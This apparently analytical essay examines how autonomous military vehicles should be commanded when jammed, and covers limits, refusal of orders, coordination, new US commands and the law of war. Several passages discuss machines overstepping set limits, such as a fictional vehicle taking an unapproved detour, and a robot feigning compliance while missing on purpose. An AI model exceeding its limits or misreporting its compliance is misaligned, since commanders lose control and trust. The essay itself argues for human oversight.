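Petraeus and Flanagan propose nearly the opposite for machines in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted on QOSHE. Commanders would write down every limit beforehand, including what the machines should do in conditions nobody anticipated. For example, a commander might let them strike armoured vehicles in a set corridor but require human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

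A long enough list of this kind is closer to detailed command, the centralised style that the journal article associates with Russia. It can also fail in unintended ways. If a village has a school in the middle, a circle with a radius of 500 metres around the school covers about 0.8 square kilometres. That may be the whole village, and the vehicles could not strike anywhere in it under jamming.

The lieutenant might do better with a short list of orders, ranked by priority. The vehicles must protect the villagers sheltering in the square, then protect the squad, then delay the enemy until six. They may not cross the river or fire into the square. If the orders conflict or do not fit the situation, the vehicles move to cover near the squad and fire only at attackers who are shooting. These limits still apply when the radio fails, because only a person can relax them.

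Robots should be able to exceed some limits but not others. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story in which a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the report fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

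Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well. On a 40-minute journey, the limit allows two extra minutes and the detour adds two minutes and 48 seconds, so few commanders would object. But a vehicle with the same freedom to exceed a limit for the mission might fire into the square. The order in the story also did not say whether the vehicle had to wait for a reply. With one more sentence, allowing a detour of up to 15 percent if nobody answered, the software would not have had to judge how much its orders mattered.

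### Command by negation

The US Navy developed command by negation in the 1970s and 1980s, when better sensors and communications threatened to overwhelm the officer directing a group of ships. Under this system, a ship's captain reports a planned action with the words "unless otherwise directed", then carries it out unless the senior officer objects.

When a vehicle is being jammed, this has the same weakness as any veto, because silence may not mean consent. An automatic receipt would at least show that the report had arrived. If the vehicle got a receipt and no objection within a minute, it could proceed. If it got no receipt, it would stay within its standing limits. But the lieutenant's tablet could send a receipt even if the lieutenant was too badly wounded to object.

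The number of reports is a problem even with a perfect link. An admiral might hear from half a dozen captains, each of whom knows what is worth reporting. If each of the 20 vehicles reports one intention every two minutes, the lieutenant receives one every six seconds. Silence is then very weak evidence of what the lieutenant thinks. The method would work better if one coordinator reported for the whole group, and only about slow actions such as a withdrawal.

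### Questioning, refusal and punishment

Orders are easiest to question before the fight, because nobody can answer once the jamming starts. In the story of the wounded soldier, the vehicle repeats its route and its main limits back to the commander before it leaves, as a human subordinate would. Software could also check orders for contradictions. If the lieutenant orders the vehicles to hold until six and never to lose more than half their number, the software could prompt the lieutenant to say which order takes priority.

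It is hard to decide whether a military robot should be able to refuse orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and there are good reasons to want something similar from a robot. A lieutenant may enter the wrong map reference and put a clinic inside the target area, or an enemy may forge an order. But a commander has to know that the force will act when told to. A robot might refuse a lawful order because its map is out of date, or because an enemy who has learned what makes it refuse has painted a red cross on an ammunition store.

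Wrongly refusing to fire and wrongly refusing to stop do different kinds of harm, so the lieutenant could allow a vehicle to decline an attack on a few listed grounds, but never to decline a genuine order to cease fire. The vehicle should also report any refusal and the reason for it. If it appeared to comply but missed on purpose, the squad would be relying on support it didn't have. With a reported refusal, a person who can see the reason, such as the sergeant in the village, could correct the map or confirm the order. Oktenli's runtime authority governance is one way to build such a check.

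*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that a court can convict a commander who does wrong, but not a robot. Nothing fully replaces punishment, though correcting faults is a fair substitute as a deterrent. Engineers can find a fault in one vehicle and correct all 20 overnight, which no army can do with soldiers. But this does nothing for a family in the village who want somebody to answer for a death. The order therefore has to name a person responsible for each decision it hands over, however a court then judges that person's conduct under the law of command responsibility.

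### Which vehicle coordinates the rest

If the sergeant is too busy to direct 20 vehicles, one of them, which Young and Kott call the "chief robot" in their survey, can assign tasks to the others. An unarmed sensor vehicle behind a solid wall is probably the best choice, because it has a good view and no reason to move forward. The lieutenant can list replacements in order, so that the next vehicle takes over if the others receive no signal from the chief robot for 15 seconds.

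The vehicles could also do without a permanent coordinator. Young and Kott describe two robots that meet in a stairwell and must decide which will patrol it. One calculates a cost of 15.3 and the other 12.7, so the robot with the lower cost takes the job. This bidding continues after any single robot is lost, but Young and Kott warn that a human commander will find the result harder to understand and control.

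Jamming may split the vehicles into groups of 12 and eight that cannot communicate with each other. Each group then chooses a coordinator, and both coordinators may send their reserves to the same street. Computer networks often prevent this by letting only a majority act, which here means at least 11 of the 20. But once the enemy has destroyed ten vehicles, the other ten cannot form a majority, so the rule would leave the force unable to act just when it was losing. An outnumbered platoon might do better if each half of the village had its own coordinator and its own limits from the start.

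Whichever vehicle is coordinating should only be able to assign the other vehicles tasks they already have permission to carry out. A faulty or captured coordinator could then still waste the force, but it could not authorise the other vehicles to fire into the square.

### Whether a machine may tell soldiers to move

The coordinator combines the views of up to 20 vehicles, so it may have more information than anybody in the village. It may detect an enemy platoon, hidden from the sergeant, coming round a mill. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect machines to direct people in cases like this. They think a "minotaur", a team in which a machine chooses the goals and people do the physical work, is more likely than the "centaur" planners usually imagine, which has a human head and a machine body. They argue that software is already better at identifying and ranking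 targets than robots are at loading guns or crossing mud. Work in Amazon's warehouses is divided in a similar way, with software telling human workers what to collect and from where.

Sparrow and Henschke expect a machine's advice to acquire the force of orders even without formal authority, because a soldier who ignores advice that is usually right puts the rest of the squad in danger. Soldiers may resist this more than Sparrow and Henschke predict. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Lushenko and Sparrow found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams directed by humans than in teams directed by machines. But soldiers under fire may not have time to object, as cadets answering a survey do.

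Sparrow and Henschke take seriously the objection that a machine cannot respect people or give them reasons, so its power over them is arbitrary. They reply that human commanders also use soldiers as means to an end and sometimes cannot justify an order to them. The reply is partly fair, but soldiers can complain about a human commander, and a court can try one. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility to some person further up the chain of command. They also note that anyone who thinks it wrong for machines to give people orders will find it hard to explain why machines may kill people.

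Separating warnings from orders helps the squad. Any private may shout "get down", and everyone does, but no one thinks the private has taken command. The coordinator could similarly warn of the platoon at the mill and suggest a route out, leaving the sergeant to decide whether the squad moves.

That distinction fails if the vehicles leave by themselves. When the armed vehicles covering the squad withdraw, the nine soldiers have to go too, whether or not anyone orders it. For the sergeant to keep control of the squad, these vehicles must not leave without the sergeant's agreement, even if the software calculates that they would be more useful elsewhere.

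### How many machines one person can direct

Published figures for how many robots human operators can control vary enormously. Osborn's *Army Robot Vehicles Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes a US Army trial in which soldiers ran four robot vehicles from two converted armoured vehicles. DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed for much larger groups. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), one of its teams designed a system for a single operator to deploy and monitor up to 250 air and ground vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team's field experiment, which tested whether one person could command more than 150 robots.

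The figures differ mainly because the person is doing different work. If each vehicle needs 20 seconds of the sergeant's attention and then runs by itself for 100 seconds, the sergeant can look after six. If fighting shortens those 100 seconds to 20, the number falls to two. To look after all 20 vehicles individually, the sergeant would have to leave each one alone for more than six minutes at a time. If the sergeant gives orders to four groups of five instead, each group has to manage alone for only a minute.

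Operators at a training range don't have to control robots while under fire. Young and Kott report experiments in which controlling robots took so much skill and attention that a unit needed a dedicated "Robotic NCO", a non-commissioned officer responsible for the machines. In a squad of nine, that would take one soldier out of the fight.

Sudden changes in the number of vehicles also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones, one of which vanished, and asked what colour it had been. People did worse when the number of drones had jumped by eight or more since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. They also tended to report a higher workload when the number had fallen by only two than when it had not changed. Losing vehicles one at a time may therefore do little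 to reduce the sergeant's workload. The task was much simpler than commanding a fight, so the result is suggestive at best.

Returning all 20 vehicles to the lieutenant as soon as the radio works may be unwise. The coordinator could send a summary first and then hand over four vehicles at a time. The lieutenant would regain authority over each group on accepting it, and the sergeant would direct the rest until then.

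The lieutenant also has to decide what to say about any limits the vehicles broke. In the story of the wounded soldier, the vehicle reviews its mission afterwards to do better next time. If the software learns from the commander's approval that exceeding a limit is acceptable whenever the result is good, it will be more likely to exceed that limit on the next mission. The lieutenant should be able to approve the outcome and still record the breach as unacceptable.

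### Rival designs for command

Petraeus and Flanagan want formations of machines, from platoon to battalion size, that carry out a commander's intent while out of contact with the commander. People would keep decisions about escalation and political purpose, and could give the machines new tasks or call them off whenever communications allowed. Petraeus and Flanagan predict that the side that waits for human approval will lose.

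In the main example offered for autonomous formations, people controlled the machines. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive operation to use only unmanned systems. Operators steered the machines, watching shared video and coordinating by hand. No soldier was exposed in the initial assault, and Russian jamming stopped none of the machines. The attack is evidence for the value of unmanned forces and good planning, but the claim about autonomous formations is still a forecast.

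Annett and Giordano call their proposal "synthesized command", or SYNTHComm. In the version that INSS published in 2025, designers build the basic logic, commanders set the mission and its ethical limits, and field supervisors stay in real-time contact and can halt the machines. A person must approve each target. Annett and Giordano accept that this causes delay, but argue that the delay allows better judgement. Their 2026 version is more flexible, with five levels of autonomy that commanders would adjust to the mission and the risk. It would include compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation and a log of every decision. At the highest levels of autonomy, people exercise their authority beforehand, through design, testing and doctrine.

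Both proposals fix limits in advance and leave escalation to people. In the village, they would work similarly while the sergeant was alive and connected. If the sergeant dies, Petraeus and Flanagan's vehicles continue within their limits, whereas Annett and Giordano's stop at a compulsory checkpoint because nobody is there to give approval. Stopping is right if the next step is firing into the square, but not if the threshold for requiring approval is so low that the vehicles cannot return fire to protect the eight remaining soldiers. INSS's version requires the chain of accountability to work "without failure at the point of engagement", which no army can promise when communications are jammed.

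Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentised", with AI used throughout command, targeting and the coordination of forces. They write from a more centralised tradition, in which political commissars share authority with commanders and Communist Party committees settle major questions. AI could suit that tradition by letting a headquarters direct many more units in detail, without relying on junior officers' initiative. But a headquarters that loses contact with its vehicles faces the same problem as a lieutenant who does, on a larger scale. Chinese planners evidently take such weaknesses in other forces seriously. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, the Chinese military has published doctrine on attacking an enemy's AI by corrupting data, disrupting algorithms and using electronic warfare.

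### Generals on the same network

Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, raised the opposite worry, that the network would work too well. He describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching video from a Predator drone, ordered a strike on a compound, and chose the size of the bomb. Another general, watching from Baghdad, told a special forces captain where to put individual soldiers. Three senior commanders gave a Marine officer in Afghanistan conflicting orders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to do no more than patrol within five miles of his base.

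The general with the bomb had a reasonable defence, since he would have to answer for the strike if it went wrong. But nobody else was doing his job during those two hours, and senior commanders can misread a battle they are watching remotely. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw units on an electronic map with no enemy near them and concluded that they were idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups too small to appear on the map.

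Autonomous vehicles could make interference by superiors worse because, unlike people, they do not resist it. Boyd described mission command as a contract in which subordinates serve their superior's intent and are left free to choose the means. If a general breaks that contract, a captain can at least complain. During the rescue of the American ship Mayaguez in 1975, the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he turned off the radios. An autonomous vehicle will act on any order that carries a valid code, and Young and Kott mention research into letting several authorities control the same robot.

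The 20 vehicles could fairly easily be designed to accept new tasks only from the lieutenant or a listed successor, so a general who wanted to move one would have to ask. Getting generals to accept this remedy is harder, because they approve the designs.

Simonetti and Tripodi fear that networks will turn commanders from coaches, who prepare others to act, into chess players who make every move themselves. Generals would then direct the platoon's vehicles while the radio worked, and nobody would direct them once it was jammed. A former Predator squadron commander told Singer that lieutenants who grow up believing the people at headquarters know better will reach high rank without having learned to decide for themselves. They would also have had little practice at writing limits for 20 vehicles that may soon lose radio contact.

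## New headquarters and units for autonomous forces

Lieutenants can practice writing limits only if they have robots to train with. An army can give the 20 vehicles to the platoon permanently, or keep them in a separate force and lend them out for specific fights. This choice determines who buys the vehicles and who trains their operators. It can also affect who may order the vehicles out of the village, though less than the American announcements of 2026 might suggest.

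### Spreading robots out or keeping them together

Spreading robots through existing units suits a force that expects to be cut off or outpaced. The robots are already with the platoon when the jamming starts. A platoon that has to ask for them can't do so over a jammed radio, and even if its radio works, the robots may arrive hours after the attack. A sergeant who has worked with the same vehicles for a year also knows their faults, such as getting stuck in wet clay or mistaking cattle for people.

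A separate robot force is better for a side that expects to be outnumbered and gets some warning. Suppose a division has ten battalions and 200 robots. If each battalion has 20 robots, the one under attack fights with 20. If the division keeps the robots in one force and sends 100 to that battalion, it fights with five times as many. Those 100 robots have 25 times the fighting strength of 20 under Lanchester's square law, or five times under his linear law.

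The best-known precedent is the tank. In 1940 France had at least as many tanks as Germany but scattered many of them among its infantry, while Germany massed its own in armoured divisions and broke through. Those divisions also contained infantry, artillery and engineers who had trained alongside the tanks, so the example only partly supports putting autonomous forces in separate units.

A separate organisation can also promote its own specialists and protect their budget from officers who would rather spend it on something else. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps. Its leaders argued that sensors, AI and autonomy could help offset opponents' greater numbers of people and equipment (Waterman, 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command*). The risk is that everyone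 outside such a corps comes to see robots as the corps's responsibility alone.

The US Army is trying to do both. A memo of 1 October 2026 created a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and put one office in charge of buying the Army's priority systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Under the same memo, the Army must build autonomy into at least six kinds of formation, including aviation, armour, supply and training. The memo also opened posts for drone specialists in "all applicable Army units" (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). Months earlier, the Army had paired development teams with existing divisions, according to its *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (U.S. Army, 2026). One team worked on reconnaissance and breaching with the 1st Cavalry Division, and another on finding targets and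 calling for fire with the 4th Infantry Division.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, the day before the Army's memo, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command. Each service would also set up its own component under the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

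Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said the command would have "service-like authorities". In the American system, the services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands direct them in operations. The nearest precedent for combining these roles is Special Operations Command, a combatant command that also trains its own people and buys some of its own equipment. Its troops usually fight under the commander responsible for the region.

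A temporary organisation, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the new command. Its chief executive is Owen West, who took leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In a memo of 30 November, described by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, they set these dates:

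| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the proposed buying and service-like authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the President a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. The President already has a general power to establish such commands, so legislation probably matters most for the unusual authorities. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let some work begin, but Hegseth cannot delegate a power that only Congress can grant. Funding is also a difficulty, because the start-up money depends on a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in October, according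 to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Joint Forces Command, the home of Project Alpha, is a discouraging precedent because it also worked across the services and the Pentagon closed it to save money.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

AutoWarCom grew out of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a much smaller body that replaced an earlier drone-buying programme, Replicator, in late 2025. CSIS puts DAWG's first budget at $225 million and the Pentagon's request for it for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that autonomous warfare would get a "sub-unified command", a headquarters beneath an existing combatant command. CSIS hoped that the new command would form around DAWG.

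In July Hegseth instead created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). By September he wanted a full combatant command. The Pentagon said the manager would lead Project Agincourt while continuing to run the existing unmanned programmes (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). DAWG's future is unclear, but the new command would do most of what DAWG was for, so it will probably absorb the group or make it redundant.

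### Why Agincourt

Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415, in which, he said, an outnumbered English army used "a new technology", the longbow, to beat the French. He compared the longbow with cheap, mass-produced drones that can destroy expensive older weapons.

The longbow was not new, since English archers had won with it at Crécy in 1346. The English also owed a good deal to deep mud and a narrow field between two woods, where the French could not use their numbers. But the comparison suggests what the Pentagon has in mind. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying equipment worth more than the attack costs. If a drone costs $2,000 and one in every 100 destroys a $4 million vehicle, the attacker spends $200,000 per vehicle, a 20-to-1 advantage. The United States has recently fared badly in this exchange. TechSpot's *Pentagon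 unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command* (2026) cites an estimate that it lost $1 billion worth of Reaper drones in the campaign against Iran.

The planned answer to bad odds is therefore to have more and cheaper weapons. The comparison with Agincourt holds even if those weapons can't choose their own targets or decide whether to retreat, since the archers didn't decide whether to retreat either. Late in the battle, Henry V feared another attack and ordered his men to kill their prisoners. He made that tactical decision because he thought he might still lose, and better bows would not have replaced his judgment.

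The number of drones could still create pressure to delegate decisions to machines later. At three people per drone, the low end of the range in Ukraine, 10,000 drones in the air at once would need 30,000 people.

### Whether the command would direct robots in battle

Most of the evidence suggests that the new headquarters are meant for buying, supplying and training. Reuters' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes a command dedicated to "building and providing" autonomous systems. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, quotes Hegseth's complaint that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Hegseth was talking about the purchasing system, whereas Adams had feared in 2001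 that battle would become too fast for human decisions.

*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) makes clear that the promise to move decisions closer to front-line units concerns procurement, though it could easily be mistaken for a version of mission command. A battalion might choose which drone to buy and get it within weeks. That could matter a great deal to the platoon in the village if the enemy has just changed its jamming frequencies, but it doesn't settle who tells the drone to attack.

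The command could eventually run some operations itself, such as long-range drone strikes. Hegseth spoke of fusing procurement with operations, the mission statement includes delivering "persistent combat power", and combatant commands normally direct forces. According to TechSpot, the command's remit covers command-and-control systems as well as drones, and its precise structure was still unclear in October. For a platoon in contact with the enemy, however, the more likely arrangement is the one special operations forces already use, in which one headquarters prepares the force and another sends it into combat.

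Another reform would change the headquarters that direct the fighting. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that American staffs still follow a 200-year-old Napoleonic model and are too slow. It proposes smaller staffs that use AI to combine intelligence and recommend actions, partly because China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. A smaller staff is harder to find and quicker to move, but it has fewer people to check the AI's plans for subtle errors.

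### Ukrainian and Russian unmanned forces

During their war, Ukraine and Russia have both created separate forces for unmanned systems while keeping drone crews in their ordinary brigades. Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military in 2024. Russia announced a similar branch at the end of that year, and one of its officers said in late 2025 that it had been formed. Russia's defence ministry also set up Rubikon in 2024, a centre whose detachments fight at the front and pass on their methods to other units.

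The separate branches therefore work as pools of specialists supporting a force that already has drones throughout. This avoids much of the original choice between concentrating drones in specialist units and spreading them across the force, but only because drones are so plentiful. CSIS estimates that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands a month, of about 400 types. An army with 200 robots per division would still have to make that choice.

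With so many crews in different units, both countries use orchestration software to track where each drone is. This software affects tactical decisions more directly than any new branch does.

### How Delta and Svod move decisions

Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, it grew one application at a time in response to units' requests, and now identifies friendly forces, keeps drones out of each other's way and carries live video. It collects information from drones, commercial satellites, microphones, allied intelligence and civilians who message a chatbot.

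Suppose a drone crew with no explosives left sees an enemy truck. Without shared software, the crew reports to its battalion, the battalion tells the brigade, and the brigade finds another unit that can attack. If each step takes four minutes, a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 7.2 kilometres in the 12 minutes this takes. If the crew can mark the truck on a shared map, a neighbouring crew might see it and claim it within two minutes, when the truck has travelled 1.2 kilometres. The decision about who attacks the truck then moves from the brigade down to the crews, or to whichever officer approves their strikes.

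The same map can also move decisions up to higher commanders. A colonel who can watch a crew's video can tell the crew which truck to hit, as the generals in Singer's article did with Predator video. CSIS says that Delta's builders concentrated on what soldiers needed and not on helping commanders to micromanage, but another army could use the same software to micromanage. Who decides depends on whose permission the software requires before a crew can claim a target, and someone can change that setting in an afternoon.

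Russia began building Svod later, alongside Glaz/Groza, a set of tools that civilians developed and drone units adopted. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* reports that Svod is less centralised than the networks Western countries have tried to build, and that Russia began building it partly because its officers could not make timely decisions in individual engagements. Russia intends Svod to let lower units respond faster. This is surprising for an army with a centralised tradition, and it is too early to say whether superiors will let junior officers use the freedom the software gives them.

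Project Ploughshares also cites the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on "cognitive action bias", the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. Software that lists targets may strengthen this bias, because a truck to attack is much easier to show on a screen than a reason to save the last drone. An outnumbered platoon may be better off saving that drone.

American forces have no equivalent of Delta. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, the basis of its plans for a joint network, but each service is still building its own software on top of Maven or alongside it. CSIS thinks a cross-service body could impose one common system, and this is perhaps the best argument for AutoWarCom. A platoon could then borrow a robot from any service and direct it using the platoon's existing tablet.

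Delta and Svod both depend on communications, so when the enemy jams signals in the village, the sergeant's map stops updating.

### Who decides after the reforms

So far these reforms have moved decisions from one person to another, and none of them by itself gives a tactical decision to a machine. For now, commanders usually choose the targets. CSIS expects orchestration software to choose them eventually, so it wants policy to treat the software as a weapon.

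Which person commands the robots can matter a great deal in a losing fight. If a separate robot company attaches its vehicles to the platoon, the lieutenant can give them orders like the platoon's own. If the company only supports the platoon, its captain keeps command of the vehicles and the lieutenant can only make requests. The captain might then withdraw ten armed vehicles to save them for the next battle, leaving nine soldiers in the village. Aviation Week's *The U.S. Army’s Ever-Expanding Push for Autonomy* (2026) reports that the Army has ordered the creation of autonomous units, so the Army will have to decide who commands the vehicles in each one.

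Ownership can also determine what a robot does when nobody can reach it. An organisation that buys software for the whole force will normally choose its default settings, including how long a vehicle waits after losing its link and whether it then holds or falls back. The lieutenant may have the authority to change those settings, but with 20 vehicles and an hour to prepare, he or she will probably leave most of them alone. In that case, a purchasing office has made the tactical decision months earlier, without knowing anything about the village.

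When every platoon shares one default, a bad choice also affects them all at once, and an enemy who captures one vehicle can learn how the others will behave. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by having the software prompt the lieutenant to confirm the few settings that govern firing and withdrawal, and by recording who chose each one.

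## What the law and policy allow, and who answers for the result

The law of war puts duties on people, including those who plan an attack hours ahead, so it still applies when a vehicle picks its own target. But the people who use the vehicle have to meet those duties earlier, when they know less about what it will find. A purchasing office that sets the vehicle's default settings and a lieutenant who accepts them both help decide whom it shoots.

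The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but accepts the core duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding customary law. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, American, British and NATO policies on military AI use different words but rest on the same three duties.

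### Meeting the duties in advance

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians. It also protects enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. The lieutenant can apply part of this rule beforehand by choosing what the vehicles may fire at, and where. Tanks on the north road are a fairly safe category because villagers don't own tanks, but "armed men" is a poor one because a farmer may carry a shotgun.

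The protocol requires an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. In a fictional scene in The Cove, software offers a commander a target with a confidence of 0.94. If that score is accurate, about six in every 100 such targets would be misidentified. That error rate might be acceptable for an empty truck but not for a man on foot. If the maker's account is right, the people who launched the drones near Bakhmut avoided the problem by treating everyone in the area as an enemy.

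Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. When giving permission for a whole night, the lieutenant has to estimate both for attacks that have not taken shape yet. Suppose the vehicles may fire at military trucks on the north road, and there is a 2 percent chance in any ten minutes that a family's car comes along it. The chance of at least one such car is about 22 percent over two hours and about 52 percent over six, so a risk that is small at any given moment can become large before the permission runs out.

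The military advantage can also shrink during the night, for example if the convoy the platoon is protecting takes another road. The vehicles will keep applying the same limit on risk to civilians unless somebody can send them the new information.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets, and to choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Jamming interferes most with the duty to cancel, because the lieutenant may learn about the family and have no way to stop the vehicle. Either the vehicle must detect the change on its own, or its permission to attack must expire before a change becomes likely.

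Deciding in advance does have one legal advantage, which is more time to get advice. The Cove's commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. A lieutenant who writes the vehicles' orders at noon can have a lawyer review them before dark.

### Whether bad odds change the rules

Some German military writers before the First World War held that necessity could override the laws of war when a force was in extreme danger. Courts have rejected this, including an American tribunal at Nuremberg, which held in 1948 that armies must follow the rules even if they lose a battle or the war as a result. The rules already take military necessity into account, for example by letting soldiers kill enemy fighters without warning. Exceptions for necessity, such as the one for some destruction of property, are written into the rules.

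Bad odds therefore do not loosen the duty of distinction, but they can affect how the other two duties apply. The advantage of stopping an attack is greater when nine soldiers will probably die if it succeeds, so proportionality may permit more incidental harm than it would if they were in less danger. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the sergeant need not spend a minute studying a figure who seems to be aiming a rocket at the squad.

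This helps the lieutenant less than it helps the sergeant. If the lieutenant expected to be outnumbered and wrote the order that afternoon, the feasible precautions were those an officer could take with several quiet hours. The vehicles may open fire in desperate circumstances, but the lieutenant made the legally important decision earlier.

The legal excuse for letting a vehicle shoot when in doubt also depends on who is in danger. As Arkin points out, a robot can risk waiting, so there is little excuse when the vehicle is alone at the edge of the village. The excuse is stronger when it is covering the squad.

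### Command responsibility after a lost link

If an armed vehicle kills a family while its radio is jammed, the lieutenant in command is not necessarily liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, though people often assume so. The doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a superior who had effective control, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. It is set out in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar version.

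Command responsibility is hard to apply to a lieutenant whose vehicle kills civilians, because a war crime requires a person with a guilty state of mind. The vehicle has none, so on an ordinary reading no subordinate has committed a crime. The doctrine applies more easily to the captain, who could be liable for failing to stop the lieutenant if the lieutenant committed a crime by sending out vehicles that were bound to hit civilians.

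Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. A commander who loses radio contact with soldiers normally keeps effective control over them, because the commander can still punish them when they return. Nobody can punish a vehicle, so once the link fails, the lieutenant can rely only on the limits set beforehand. A court might count those limits as control, particularly a timer that was still running, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

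Knowledge is a matter of degree. Suppose tests showed that the vehicles pick a wrong target once in every 200 attacks, and they make 100 attacks that night. The chance of at least one mistake is about 39 percent. The lieutenant knows a mistake is quite likely, but not where or when it would happen. Gunners know much the same about artillery, and courts do not treat every stray shell as a crime. The case against the lieutenant would be much stronger if the lieutenant had known from a report that the cameras mistook rakes for rifles and had used the vehicles in a farming village anyway.

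The duty to prevent or punish still partly applies. The lieutenant can narrow what the vehicles are permitted to do before the fight, and afterwards can report the deaths, preserve the vehicle's log and take vehicles with the same fault out of use. These steps would matter in judging the lieutenant's conduct, even though they do not punish anyone.

Command responsibility is thus poorly suited to the vehicle's own mistakes, and prosecutors would do better to look at what the lieutenant did personally. A commander who uses a vehicle to kill civilians is guilty in the same way as one who uses a rifle. Carelessness is harder to prosecute. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so a lieutenant who failed to read the test report might escape conviction there. National military law can cover more conduct, such as neglect of duty. The state also remains responsible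 for what its forces do, and may owe the family compensation even if no individual is guilty.

If the vehicles had instead driven off and left the nine soldiers without cover, the law of war would have little bearing, because it mainly protects civilians and the enemy, not an army's own troops. The soldiers' families would have to rely on military discipline and on whether anyone had recorded who chose the withdrawal setting.

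### Sparrow's argument and the replies

Robert Sparrow thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than the wording of legal doctrine. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, because this is part of the respect fighters owe to those they kill. Sparrow then considered who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people.

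Sparrow concluded that when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, responsibility cannot fairly fall on its designers, the commander or the machine, and that using such weapons is therefore unethical. The designers may have warned that the machine would sometimes make this mistake, and the more it learns and decides for itself, the less they can predict. The commander gave the order but did not choose the target. The machine chose it, but punishing a machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are too young to take the blame.

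Those who hold the commander responsible usually argue that the commander knowingly accepted a risk. Officers already answer for weapons that sometimes miss, they say, and a tested vehicle is no different. Sparrow anticipated this argument and answered that an autonomous weapon goes wrong through its own choices, unlike a shell that misses by chance. On this view, blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine's choices explain more of what happens.

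This answer is weaker than it looks, because the fairness of blaming a commander depends largely on whether they could have foreseen and avoided the harm. If good tests show how often the vehicle shoots civilians in villages, the lieutenant can make an informed decision about using it, whether the mistakes come from wind or from software. Sparrow's argument still works for a machine whose behaviour nobody can forecast, such as one whose supplier replaced its software the week before, but in that case the blame falls on whoever sent an untested machine to a place with civilians in it.

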